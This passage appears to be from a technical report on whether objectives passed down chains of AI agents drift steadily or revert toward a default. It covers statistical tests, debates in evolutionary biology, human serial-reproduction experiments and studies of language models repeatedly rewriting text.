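### How long a chain has to be

In the earlier example of a weak pull toward a distant default (θ = 0.02 and m = 100), the average deviation after five layers is 9.6 minutes, compared with 10 under a constant bias of 2 minutes per layer. With σ = 1, single chains vary around either average by about 2.2 minutes, so the 0.4-minute difference is too small to detect in a single chain.

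The comparison also makes the models look easier to tell apart than they are, because it assumes that the developer already knows β. A chain with no pull and a bias of 1.92 minutes per layer would also average 9.6 minutes at layer 5. If the developer has to estimate β from the same data, only the bend in the curve separates the models. A simple measure of the bend is the distance the chain covers in its first half minus the distance it covers in its second half. This difference averages zero under constant bias, with a standard deviation of σ√n, and averages m(1 − φⁿᐟ²)² under mean reversion.

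| Layers | Average bend under mean reversion | Standard deviation under constant bias | Chains needed for a bend of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 651 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 3.2 | 47 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 40.4 | 10.0 | 1 |

In short chains, halving the length multiplies the number of chains needed by about eight. Running more chains removes noise, but it doesn't correct for a first handoff that differs from the rest, as may happen if the first agent reads a person's wording and the others read each other's. An extra 0.9 minutes at that handoff would give a ten-layer chain the same bend as the pull toward the prior does.

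As a rule, a chain has to run for at least roughly 1/θ layers to tell the two models apart. By then, a mean-reverting chain has covered about 63% of the distance to its default. With m = 10 and θ = 0.2, the rule gives a minimum of five layers, but after six the average bend and the standard deviation are both 2.4 minutes, so the developer would still need several chains. If there is no bend over n layers, the pull is probably not much larger than 1/n, but it could be any amount smaller.

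Recording the same chain in finer detail does not solve this problem. Perron and Shiller found in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis* that, over a wide range of cases, the power to detect reversion depends more on the time the data span than on the number of observations. In a simulation in *Mean Reverting Portfolios via Penalized OU-Likelihood Estimation* (2018), sampling ten times as often over the same span improved the estimate of the noise but not of the pull, while a span five times as long improved both. A developer studying a single agent therefore learns more about the pull from a longer task than from a more detailed log.

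The average over a whole chain that starts at the objective also underestimates the chain's saturation level. Formulas for the continuous version in Han and Kordzakhia (2025), *On Finite Time Span Estimators of Parameters for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes*, imply that the average is 63% too low after 1/θ layers and still 10% too low after 10/θ layers.

### Starting on both sides of the default

A developer who can choose the starting point can run a much stronger test. If the agents' default seems to be 110 minutes a ticket, the developer can start one chain with a brief for 160 minutes and another with a brief for 60. As with the two heads of support earlier, constant bias leaves the average gap between the chains at 100 minutes, while a pull of 0.2 shrinks it by a fifth at every layer, to 33 minutes after five. Under constant bias, noise gives the gap after five layers a standard deviation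 of only √10, or 3.2 minutes, so the two results are easy to tell apart.

The design also works when the pull is weak. If the default is 20 minutes a ticket and the pull is 0.02, the developer can start one chain at 120 minutes and the other at 20. After five layers the gap has narrowed by 9.6 minutes on average, which is three times the standard deviation of the change in the gap under constant bias. These two short chains separate the models better than a single chain of fifty layers. Any bias the chains share cancels out of the gap, so the developer does not need to know β. Also, in a short chain the gap narrows in proportion to θ, whereas the bend in a single chain is proportional to θ², which is tiny when θ is small.

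Starting points on both sides of the default are still better when the scale allows them. Suppose every manager cuts the allowance by 10%. After five layers, 160 minutes has become 94 and 60 has become 35, so the gap has shrunk from 100 minutes to 59, the same as with a pull of 0.1 toward 110 minutes. But both allowances have fallen, whereas a pull toward 110 would have raised the lower one.

If the chains meet at the value of the briefs that the agents write without a specific objective, the pull is probably toward the agents' default. If they meet to one side of that value, a bias may be acting along with the pull. If the gap between the chains stops closing before it reaches zero, some information about the original requests is still getting through. With many starting points, the developer can regress the values at layer n on the starting values. The slope is 1 under constant bias and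 φⁿ under mean reversion.

### False signs of reversion

Researchers who use a single starting point usually regress the change at each layer on the current level, as Dongre and colleagues did for conversations. The slope is −θ under mean reversion and zero under constant bias. However, a negative slope can also appear without mean reversion.

Suppose every agent receives the original message and writes a brief for 110 minutes plus an independent random error. If one brief is 3 minutes too long, the next is on average 3 minutes shorter because the error does not repeat. The change is uₖ₊₁ − uₖ, where u is the error. Its covariance with the current level is minus the variance of u, so the slope is −1. No agent inherits a deviation here, so the slope is not evidence that each layer removes one. A slope near −1 shows only that the current value does little to predict the next. To test whether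 the agents would correct a real distortion, the developer has to introduce one.

Errors in measurement have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If the score for one brief happens to be too high, the next score will probably be lower even when the brief has not changed. Let V be the variance of the true values along the chain and s² the variance of the measurement error. The regression then estimates the retention as roughly

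φV/(V + s²)

If a tenth of the variance in the scores is measurement error, a chain with no pull appears to have a pull of 0.1 and a half-life of under seven layers. *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error* (Li, Kenney and Gu, 2026) addresses this problem in data on gut bacteria. When the model included measurement error, most half-lives came out at two to six days, much longer than earlier estimates that had ignored it. The correction needs a lot of data. In simulations with a true pull rate of 1 and as much measurement variance as real variance, the upper end of the 95% interval was typically about 100 times the lower end with 100 observations, and about twice the lower end with 5,000.

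Language models add this kind of noise when they write or score the text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeated runs of a prompt can give different outputs even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from word choice. At temperature 0.7, sometimes every run gave a different output. An experimenter can estimate the measurement error by scoring each brief several times. The gap between two chains is less vulnerable to this noise, because random scoring errors make the gap more variable but don't shrink it on average. This holds only if the experimenter chooses the starting briefs by what they ask for rather than by their scores, since briefs picked for very high or low scores will tend to score closer to the middle the next time.

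A bounded scale can also make constant bias look like mean reversion, because measured drift has to stop at the end of the scale. If the scale compresses large differences, the flattening can begin long before the end. Suppose a similarity score equals e^(−d/50), where d is the deviation in minutes. Under a constant bias of 2 minutes per layer, and ignoring noise, d grows linearly without limit, while the score is multiplied by e^(−0.04) at each layer. The score therefore behaves exactly as it would under mean reversion toward zero with a half-life of about 17 layers. A score that levels off is better evidence of mean reversion if it settles well short of the end of its scale, and better still if chains that start beyond that level return to it.

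### Unit-root tests

Economists' standard way to check whether a series returns to a fixed level or drifts away from it is a unit-root test, named for the case in which φ, the coefficient on the previous value, equals one. The best-known version, which goes back to David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, regresses the change in the series on its previous level and divides the slope by its standard error. A sufficiently negative result is evidence of reversion.

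The usual tables for such a ratio are wrong here because, when φ is exactly one, its estimate has a skewed distribution with a long left tail, as Sørensen (2005) explains in lecture notes. In a random walk of fifty layers with no bias and no pull, the fitted slope averages about −0.1, and a test with the ordinary 5% cutoff of −1.64 would find reversion in over 40% of such walks. MacKinnon (1990) used simulations to calculate better cutoffs in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, and a 2010 reissue gives a large-sample value of −2.86 for a regression with a constant.

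That value is unsuitable for a test against constant bias because it assumes a random walk without drift. MacKinnon notes that if the series has a steady drift, the ratio approaches an ordinary normal distribution in large samples but may follow a different one in smaller samples. Adding a time trend to the regression removes the dependence on β. The cutoff is then −3.41 in large samples, −3.50 for 50 observations and −3.66 for 20. The shortest series in the 2010 simulations had 20 observations, and many chains of agents are shorter than that.

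Including the trend in the test uses up information, which makes real reversion harder to detect. It also changes what a positive result means, because the test can now correctly detect reversion to a moving line. For example, a brief might lose 2 minutes at every layer forever while the random errors around that loss fade. Before concluding that drift levels off, the developer has to check that the line is flat.

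Dickey and Fuller (1981), in *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root*, also studied a joint test of whether the constant is zero and φ is one. Rejecting that joint hypothesis does not distinguish the two models either, because constant bias and mean reversion both violate it.

Failing to detect mean reversion is weak evidence for constant bias because, as Sørensen points out, a mean-reverting series with a small pull behaves much like one with φ = 1 in small samples. Sørensen doubts that statistics can settle the question for most economic series and thinks it hardly matters, since simple models should not be used to forecast twenty years ahead. Setting the question aside is reasonable for a hierarchy that will never be longer than the one tested, but less so for a developer who tests five layers and deploys fifty.

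Simulation can replace the published tables. Li and colleagues fit a model with no pull, generate many artificial data sets from it, and compare the evidence for reversion in the real and artificial data. For agents, the artificial chains should have a constant bias and match the real ones in number, length, noise and measurement error.

### A dispute in evolutionary biology

Biologists use the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process to describe how a trait such as body size evolves along a family tree of species, with a pull toward an optimal value. The alternative is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no pull or bias. Biologists have argued in detail over how far to trust fits of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

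In *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015) measured how often the usual method finds a pull that does not exist. They simulated a trait evolving by Brownian motion on 56,000 trees with between 25 and 1,000 species. They then fitted both models and compared them with a likelihood-ratio test, which should have wrongly preferred the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model 5% of the time. With 25 species, it did so about 10% of the time on trees with constant branching rates and 19.1% of the time on trees whose branching sped up sharply toward the present. Half the published studies they surveyed had 58 species or fewer.

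Measurement error had a larger effect. Cooper and colleagues added error equivalent to how much a trait would change over 1%, 5% or 10% of the tree's total age. The table gives the share of data sets in which the test selected the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model.

| Species | No error | 1% error | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.5% | 15.7% | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 7.8% | 25.1% | 80.7% | 95.7% |
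| 1,000 | 3.9% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

More data lowered the rate when there was no measurement error and raised it when there was. Cooper and colleagues point out that the test is right to reject pure Brownian motion in these cases, since the data also contain error. The mistake is to conclude that evolution pulled the trait toward a particular value. For a chain of fifty layers with σ = 1, the 5% condition corresponds to a measurement error of only about 1.6 minutes.

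Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Note on “A Cautionary Note”*, replied that the problem lay in relying on significance alone. The two models form a continuum, and a fitted pull with a half-life longer than the tree's age describes nearly the same evolution as Brownian motion. The team reran part of the study and counted an error as serious only when even the upper end of the half-life's uncertainty range was shorter than the tree's age. In 200 simulated trees with 25 species each, the significance test was wrong for 12%, but serious errors occurred in only 2.5%. No serious errors occurred in the 600 trees with 200 or more species. The team also showed that measurement error causes less bias when the model includes it.

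Grabowski and colleagues make the stronger case about how to interpret a fitted pull, though the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Cooper and colleagues had already recommended looking at the half-life and noted that many of the wrongly preferred models were practically the same as Brownian motion. Their warning still applies to anyone who reports only which model fits better or who leaves out measurement error.

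Grabowski and colleagues also object that Cooper and colleagues tested only a single optimum, while biologists mostly use the process to compare several, for example for grazing and browsing animals. This defense helps less with agents, since the usual question is whether a chain approaches one default. But shifts between well-separated optima give more information about the pull because they cause large, predictable movements, and a brief that starts far from the default is informative for the same reason.

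The biologists' error rates do not transfer to agents, because species on a tree share ancestors, the data usually cover only living species, and Brownian motion has no bias. A developer, by contrast, can record every layer, run independent chains and choose where they start. But the advice to compare the half-life with the length of the record applies directly. A fitted half-life of 40 layers from a ten-layer chain is little reason to expect drift to level off.

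### Checks for an experiment on drift

- Is the chain longer than the estimated half-life, including the upper end of its uncertainty range?
- Did chains start from different places, preferably on both sides of the suspected default, and did the gap between them close?
- Does the level lie well short of the end of the scale, and does the drift also flatten on a scale that does not compress large differences?
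- How much do repeated measurements of the same output differ, and does the analysis allow for it?
- Would simulated chains with constant bias, and the same length and noise, produce an equally good fit to mean reversion?
- Does the level match what the models produce without a specific objective, or could a correction toward the objective explain it?

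## Transmission chains of people

Testing whether chains revert to their participants' prior requires knowing that prior, which nobody did in the earliest experiments, published by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in 1932. An Egyptian hieroglyph resembling an owl became a cat as one person after another redrew it from memory, and a Native American folk tale lost many of its supernatural details as English speakers retold it. *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reprinted chapter of the 1932 book, describes stories and designs passing from person to person until they reach a "conventionalised form", which implies that drift levels off.

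Bartlett's drawings could not establish that people drift toward familiar things, because he had no separate measure of what the participants expected. A series that ended in a cat fits that idea, but so would one that ended in a dog. The published series may also not have been typical. Carbon and Albrecht, in *Bartlett's schema theory*, asked raters to score another of Bartlett's series, in which a face-like drawing came to look more and more like a face. The ratings rose from 3.0 to 6.6 on a seven-point scale over the first six reproductions. But when 177 students took part in new chains with six starting pictures, the average rating fell from 4.0 to 3.3. None of five experiments reproduced Bartlett's trend, even when the instructions told people to draw a face.

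### The fish-width experiments

*A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) fully describes the fish experiments that tested its Bayesian model. Xu and Griffiths tried to control the prior by teaching it to participants, who learned to tell fish-farm fish from ocean fish by width alone. Ocean fish could be anywhere from 2.63 to 5.75 cm wide, while farm fish varied around a standard width of 3.66 cm for one group (here the narrow group) and 4.72 cm for the other (the wide group). Participants practiced until they scored at least 80% of what the best possible strategy would achieve.

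Each participant then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another fish until its width seemed to match. The first person in each group did this for 120 widths spread evenly over the whole range. The next person saw the first person's 120 reproductions, and so on through 18 people, so each group produced 120 chains.

In a second experiment, each participant later had to copy their own reproductions. Each participant produced three chains of 40 reproductions, starting from widths of 2.63, 4.19 and 5.76 cm. To hide the fact that participants were copying their own reproductions, Xu and Griffiths shuffled the chains and mixed in 40 control fish with widths drawn from the trained distribution, which participants reproduced only once.

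| Average width (cm) | Narrow group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mean | 3.66 | 4.72 |
| First experiment, 1st person | 4.22 | 4.21 |
| First experiment, 18th person | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| Second experiment, last 20 reproductions | 3.32 | 4.01 |
| Second experiment, control fish | 3.63 | 4.53 |

The groups began at almost the same width and separated in the order predicted by their training. Drift by the same amount at every step, whatever people expected, would not have separated them. Once the current width was accounted for, the previous width was barely correlated with the next one, with partial correlations of 0.04 and 0.01 in the two groups. That is unsurprising when each step involves a new person. The second experiment is more informative because people could have remembered their own earlier answers, yet the correlations were still only 0.07 and 0.11.

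The strength of the pull is less clear. Xu and Griffiths report a slope of −0.34 in both groups when they compare the change in width with the current width. Read as a regression coefficient, this is a pull of 0.34, with a half-life of less than two people. Other figures suggest a weaker pull. Successive widths had correlations of 0.91 and 0.86. In a chain whose spread is steady, that correlation equals the retention (one minus the pull), so the pull would be closer to 0.1 or 0.15. In the second experiment, most people needed about 20 reproductions before their three chains came together, whereas a pull of 0.34 would have shrunk the original gap of 3.13 cm to about a millimeter after eight.

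### Why the chains settled too low

Both groups ended below the width they had learned. The wide group started about half a centimeter below its trained mean and finished one centimeter below it. If training had set the prior, mean reversion would have increased this group's widths toward the trained mean.

People may reproduce every fish slightly too thin, but a single bias shared by both groups does not easily explain the results. This analysis is not Xu and Griffiths's, who did not fit the combined recursion to their data. Nobody in these chains saw the original fish again, so γ is zero, and a constant bias β would move the level from m to m + β/θ. If both groups had fully learned their trained means and had the same bias and pull, they would fall short of those means by the same amount. In the first experiment, the narrow group fell short by 0.46 cm and the wide group by 1.04 cm. The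 same bias could produce both figures only if the wide group's pull were less than half the narrow group's, but the correlations suggest that the wide group's pull was, if anything, stronger.

Xu and Griffiths suspected instead that participants combined the training with an idea they already had of how wide fish are. To measure that idea, they repeated the second experiment without training. On average, the chains that started at 5.76 cm fell by 2.21 cm and those that started at 2.63 cm rose by 0.91 cm, so both ended at about 3.54 cm.

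This is the two-sided test described earlier, and it rules out a constant bias acting alone, which would have left the gap between the chains at 3.13 cm. Xu and Griffiths did drop participants whose chains failed to cross, so convergence was partly a condition for inclusion. But they dropped only six of 34 people for any reason, so at least 28 showed the effect.

A prior between 3.54 and 4.72 cm explains why the wide group moved down from 4.21 cm and why it fell further short of its training than the narrow group did. It doesn't explain why the narrow group settled at 3.20 cm in one experiment and 3.32 cm in the other, because a compromise between 3.54 and 3.66 cm can't be lower than 3.54 cm.

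A compromise and a constant bias together can account for all of this. Let w be the weight of the training, T the trained mean and u the width people expected beforehand. The level is then

wT + (1 − w)u + β/θ

and for untrained people it is u + β/θ. The averages from the second experiment and the untrained chains give w = 0.65, u = 4.0 cm and β/θ = −0.46 cm. With a pull between 0.1 and 0.2, the bias would be between half a millimeter and a millimeter per reproduction. The fit is exact, but that is no evidence for it, since three unknowns can match any three averages of this kind.

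The case for a bias depends on how much weight the narrow group's low level deserves. In the second experiment, that level was 0.22 cm below the untrained level, which is less than the standard error of about 0.25 cm implied by the published test statistics. The first experiment had 120 chains per group, but the same 18 people produced all of them, so one person with a habit of drawing thin fish would have shifted every chain. A later experiment with two colors of fish makes chance a less likely explanation, because the chains for the narrower color settled at 3.10 cm, more than two standard errors below the untrained level. A small downward bias in addition to reversion therefore seems probable, though the experiments were not designed to isolate one.

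The final shortfall is hard to see in a single step, as the control fish show. On average, the narrow group reproduced them only 0.03 cm below the trained mean, and the wide group 0.19 cm below. Under the combined recursion, a settled chain's shortfall equals the one-step shortfall at the trained mean divided by the total pull. The final shortfalls of 0.34 and 0.71 cm therefore imply pulls of roughly 0.09 and 0.27, again weaker than a pull of 0.34. In the narrow group, the average error was less than 1% for one reproduction of the control fish and 9% at the end of the chain.

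### Chains with more than one attractor

The experiment with two colors also tested whether chains always settle around a single value. Participants learned that fish of one color averaged 3.66 cm and fish of the other 4.72 cm. When the color was visible, the chains for the two colors settled at different widths for 34 of 35 people, averaging 3.10 and 3.91 cm. When all the fish were gray, a distribution with two peaks still fitted significantly better than one with a single peak for 18 of the 34 people whose data could be analyzed. The default therefore depended on what people could see. A support agent might likewise have different defaults for tickets marked "billing" and "outage", and averaging them would not accurately describe either type.

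Chains of people who learn mathematical functions show the same thing with more complicated material. In one experiment, 288 students saw horizontal bars of different lengths and predicted the height of a matching vertical bar. Each student learned from 50 examples, then made predictions without feedback, and those predictions became the next student's examples. Earlier studies had shown that people find it easiest to learn that one quantity rises in a straight line with another, so the experimenters knew the likely prior without having to teach it.

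Eight chains of nine students started from each of four pairings of lengths and heights: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and a random scatter. Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had converged to a rising line, and the chains that started with one kept it. No constant change to the predictions would turn the other three starting points into the same rising line, so these results are hard to explain without a pull toward a preferred form.

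Three chains ended with a falling line instead. Two of them had started with a falling line and the third with random pairs. Another chain had not converged after nine students. All eight chains that began with a falling line kept it for at least one generation, and three others produced one along the way. This pattern resembles the jumps in the earlier example of a brief with two readings. Nine generations are too few to tell whether the remaining falling lines would have lasted.

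Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2021), in *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, mapped attractors in much finer detail. Each participant saw a dot on an image and had to put it back in the same place from memory. The next participant saw the dot where the last one had put it. Each image had about 500 chains of 20 people, with starting points scattered evenly. After one step, the dots were still statistically indistinguishable from an even scatter. By about the twentieth step, they had gathered in stable clusters, for example near the corners and edges of a triangle and around many separate landmarks in a photograph.

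An older model of spatial memory treats each response as a weighted average of the true position and a nearby prototype, plus noise. This is the mean-reverting recursion with several defaults, so some of the original message can survive. The chain loses the dot's exact position, but if it ends at one corner of a triangle, it probably did not start near another corner. If agents have separate defaults for "fast" and "thorough" support, a long hierarchy may likewise preserve which one the head of support wanted but lose the number of minutes.

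Dots can cluster near landmarks without being pulled there. If people remember positions near landmarks more precisely, dots there move less at each step and accumulate, even if every direction is equally likely. Langlois and colleagues found better precision near landmarks, but they also found that neighboring dots tended to move the same way. Small differences in direction between neighbors were 1.8 to 4.4 times as common as chance would produce, which steps in random directions cannot explain. Their preferred model includes both effects.

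Langlois and colleagues also found that the attractors can change, whereas in the Gaussian chain a noisier message speeds up reversion but leaves the default where it is. When they cut the viewing time from 1,000 to 200 milliseconds, the final pattern became simpler. Doubling the delay before the response made no significant difference. If agents behave similarly, the defaults that a developer measures with clear briefs may differ from those that appear with hurried or vague ones.

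### From people to AI agents

We can infer little about AI agents from the size of the pull in these experiments. A person who glimpses a fish for half a second has no exact record of it, whereas an agent can copy a brief word for word. The participants were also trying to reproduce what they saw, while a manager agent has to turn one instruction into several different ones, so some of its changes are deliberate.

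The form of the process is more likely to carry over. In the fish experiments, 18 people in sequence and one person working alone produced much the same pattern, as the recursion predicts when each step depends only on the last output. This supports using the same model for a hierarchy and for a single agent on a long task. The effect also extends beyond widths and positions to spoken sentences. In *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021) had people repeat sentences along a chain. The changes people made were best predicted by language models that use abstract information about the preceding words, such as phrase structure. This is evidence of a pull toward expected wording, but it does not show where a long chain would settle.

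None of these participants had a goal beyond accuracy. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to delegation in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*. They asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow and red nutrients costing 2, 6 and 10 units. The best solution was one blue nutrient per plant. Each person made six attempts, saw a score after each, and wrote advice for the next generation. Each chain had four generations of three people, and everyone after the first generation chose one predecessor's advice to follow.

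In half the chains the plants were gray, and scores rose by about 17 points per generation. In the other half the plants were colored, which encouraged people to match nutrients to plants. The most common solution in those chains used this matching and cost about five times as much as the best one, and scores did not improve significantly. Both groups received the same kind of feedback, and people in both usually followed the highest-scoring adviser, but those with colored plants tried fewer different solutions. The combined recursion treats the correction γ and the pull θ as independent. They probably were not independent here, because people drawn to color matching seldom tried the alternatives from which they could have learned that it was wasteful. Four generations are too few to tell whether the chains with colored plants had settled or were improving slowly.

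Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, found a similar limit in an experiment with 1,250 people who built on one another's solutions to an optimization problem. When people's biases pointed away from the best solution, the chains converged on worse ones. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes the outcome as a middle ground between bias and local improvement. The combined recursion also puts a chain with both a pull and a correction at a middle ground. The same paper found that when an algorithm introduced a better solution that went against people's biases, people could lose it quickly as they passed it on, unless they encountered it repeatedly. For a hierarchy of agents, this favors restating the objective at many layers over stating it once at the top, however clearly.

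## Chains of language models rewriting text

Researchers can make chains of language models much longer than chains of people, and can start many chains from the same text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. At every step, a fresh copy of a model received only an instruction and the text from the previous step. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write something original inspired by it, or to continue it. For each of these three tasks and each of six models, they started five chains from each of 20 texts, which were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments.

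One of the comments was an angry message from a Vietnam veteran breaking off a friendship. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the message still ended the friendship and gave reasons, but the insults were gone. The chain that took inspiration from the message ended with an appeal for empathy and authentic relationships, and the one that continued the message ended with a tribute to a dead friend.

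Software scored every text on toxicity (0 to 1), positivity (−1 to 1), difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length (in characters).

### From slope to pull

Perez and colleagues compared where the chains started with where they ended. For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line across the 100 chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

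If the next 50 steps change a text in the same way as the first 50 did, the value settles at I/(1 − s), the point that the line maps to itself, where I is the line's intercept and s is its slope. This point is called the attractor's position, and 1 − s is called its strength. As in the earlier test with many starting points, constant bias would give a slope of 1 and therefore no attractor.

If the retention φ is the same at every step, then s = φ⁵⁰, which gives φ = s^(1/50).

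| Slope over 50 steps (s) | Strength (1 − s) | Retention per step (φ) | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 329 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.986 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.955 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.912 | 7.5 |

An attractor with a strength of 0.5 erases half the differences between the starting texts in 50 steps, but a ten-step chain would still preserve 87% of them.

The conversion assumes that all steps are alike, but the first may differ because it turns human prose into machine prose. If the first step removed 40% of the differences and later steps removed none, the slope would be 0.6 after both ten and 50 steps. If every step retained the same share, a slope of 0.6 after 50 steps would imply 0.90 after ten. Perez and colleagues found that the distribution of scores usually kept moving away from the shape it had after the first step, so a single jump can't explain most of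 the results. This was less often true for rephrasing, where the first step may account for more of the slope. They also estimated the attractors from the first ten steps alone and judged by eye that the predictions agreed with the texts at step 50.

### What makes the pull stronger

The fitted line converged for all 72 combinations of model, task and property. These results are not independent, since they share starting texts, but if there were no pull, many of the slopes should have been above 1 by chance.

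Attractors were stronger in more open-ended tasks. Their strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher (95% interval) for continuing a text than for rephrasing it, with taking inspiration in between. If rephrasing had a slope of 0.5, a difference of 0.3 would shorten the half-life from 50 steps to 22. To check that freedom was the cause, the team told Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". The attractors grew stronger with the freedom allowed for every property except length. This agrees with the Gaussian model, in which a vaguer brief gives the reader's expectations more weight. A manager agent that divides an instruction into subtasks probably has more freedom than a paraphraser, so the rephrasing chains may understate the strength of its attractors.

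GPT-4o mini, the newest model in the study, and Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two Llamas, had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. Newer models have since superseded all six that the study tested. If the trend continued, current models would preserve more of a text at each step. Any constant bias would then move a chain further, because it shifts the saturation level by β/θ and weaker attractors mean a smaller θ.

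Developers' training choices also influence where the attractors are. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The training lowered the attractor for length, raised the one for difficulty, and strengthened the pull toward low toxicity. A new version of the same model may therefore have different attractors.

### Why length is the cleanest test

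Toxicity had the strongest attractors, 0.24 to 0.47 stronger than those for length, but they lay close to zero, the bottom of the scale. If a constant bias lowered toxicity by 0.02 at every step until it reached zero, the slope after 50 steps would be 0, which the method would count as a perfect attractor. The toxicity results therefore do little to distinguish mean reversion from constant bias. Positivity has the same problem near both ends of its scale.

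The team also chose the starting texts to cover a wide range of scores, which can lower the slope even without any pull, as with the false signs of reversion discussed earlier.

Length avoids most of these difficulties, since a count of characters has no measurement error and texts can grow well beyond their original size. A slope below 1 still doesn't prove reversion by itself. If every step cut a text by 1%, the slope after 50 steps would be 0.61 and the apparent attractor would be a text of zero length. But GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B made texts longer on average. Adding a fixed number of characters at each step would give a slope of exactly 1, and adding a fixed percentage would give a slope above 1. Texts can lengthen with a slope below 1 only if short texts gain more characters than long ones. Unless the texts were hitting an output limit, this is good evidence of reversion, though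 the pull on length was weak.

### Chains that settle in more than one place

With both Llama models, the positivity scores ended in two clusters, which a single mean cannot describe. If half the chains finish near 0.9 and half near −0.5, the mean is 0.2, where there may be hardly any texts. Extrapolating the fitted line to later steps is also unreliable, because it implies that another 50 steps would bring the clusters closer together, while texts that have settled in a cluster may stay there. If the starting text influences which cluster a chain joins, the final text retains some information about the original, as it did when people's dots gathered at different corners of a triangle.

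Perez and colleagues also alternated two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, within a chain. In the linear theory, a mixed chain always settles between its members' defaults. The chains they tested often did, but not always, so individual models' defaults are only a rough guide to where a mixed hierarchy will settle.

The strangest chains came from Mistral 7B when it continued a text about making the board game xiangqi accessible to disabled players. In one chain, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step, and by step 45 the text consisted of hashtags and short descriptions. After a jump, such texts sometimes returned to their earlier length. Neither constant bias nor a steady pull produces such sudden jumps. The team removed the hashtags before the main analysis, so the slopes don't reflect this behavior.

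### A prior or only a fixed point

The telephone-game chains show where texts settle, but not whether that point reflects the model's prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses chains designed to test this for GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted his lifespan. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and a fresh copy of the model made the next prediction from it. If GPT-4 samples its answers from a Bayesian posterior, the Griffiths–Kalish theorem implies that the distribution of its predictions converges to its prior.

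For each quantity, Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 iterations and used a statistical test to estimate when the answers had stopped changing.

| Quantity | Starting values | Iterations to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a coin lands heads | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 1 |
| Man's lifespan | up to 150 years | 2 |
| Baking time of a cake | up to 120 minutes | 3 |
| Running time of a film | up to 800 minutes | 5 |
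| Strength of a cause that produces an effect | 0.3 and 0.7 | 7 |
| Strength of a cause that prevents an effect | 0.3 and 0.7 | 8 |
| Reign of a pharaoh | up to 100 years | 8 |
| Length of a poem | up to 200 lines | 10 |
| Earnings of a film | up to $3 billion | 11 |

The everyday quantities converge in roughly the order expected from the Gaussian model. Lifespans and baking times fall in a narrow range, so expectations outweigh the message and the chain converges quickly. Film earnings vary enormously, so the message carries more weight. However, an estimate that convergence takes 11 iterations is weak evidence of leveling off in a chain of 12.

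Zhu and Griffiths report that the answers about coins gradually moved toward the extremes, until most were close to 0 or 1. The test result showing convergence after one iteration is therefore misleading. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. It probably missed the change because, when answers spread from the middle toward both ends, neither set is higher overall. A developer who tracked only the average brief could miss the same kind of change.

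Zhu and Griffiths interpret the final distributions as GPT-4's priors, and found that they looked similar to people's priors in the same tasks. They acknowledge that this interpretation depends on the model acting as an approximately Bayesian reader. Perez and colleagues prefer to refer only to the fixed point of a repeated process, because they consider it problematic to assume that language models have priors as people do. Their method does not need that assumption.

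If a chain reveals a model's prior, as the mean-reversion view holds, that prior should also help explain the model's answers outside the chain. Zhu and Griffiths tested this by putting the recovered prior into a Bayesian model of GPT-4's judgments about causes, using new sample sizes, and the results give the idea modest support. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the average error was slightly larger with the recovered prior.

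A fixed point may instead depend on both the model and the task. In the telephone-game chains, the attractor for positivity was 0.11 to 0.47 higher when models took inspiration from a text than when they rephrased it. The Gaussian model does not predict this difference, because in that model a vaguer message changes only the speed of convergence. The Bayesian account can accommodate it, since an instruction can change the prior as well as the task. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines the prior this way, as conditional on the model's instructions. That definition reconciles the two views, but it means that a prior measured under one set of instructions may not apply under another. On either view, a developer who wants to know where a hierarchy will settle should measure the default under the instructions the agents will receive.

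### How a slight preference takes over

Ren and colleagues introduced a preference into a model and observed what happened to it along a chain of copies. The model saw examples in which combinations of five objects did or did not switch on a light. It inferred which objects switched on the light and then wrote new examples, from which the next copy had to infer the rule again. The team named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant sentence to the instructions, telling the model to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made "screen: off" a more familiar phrase and so a slightly more likely answer.

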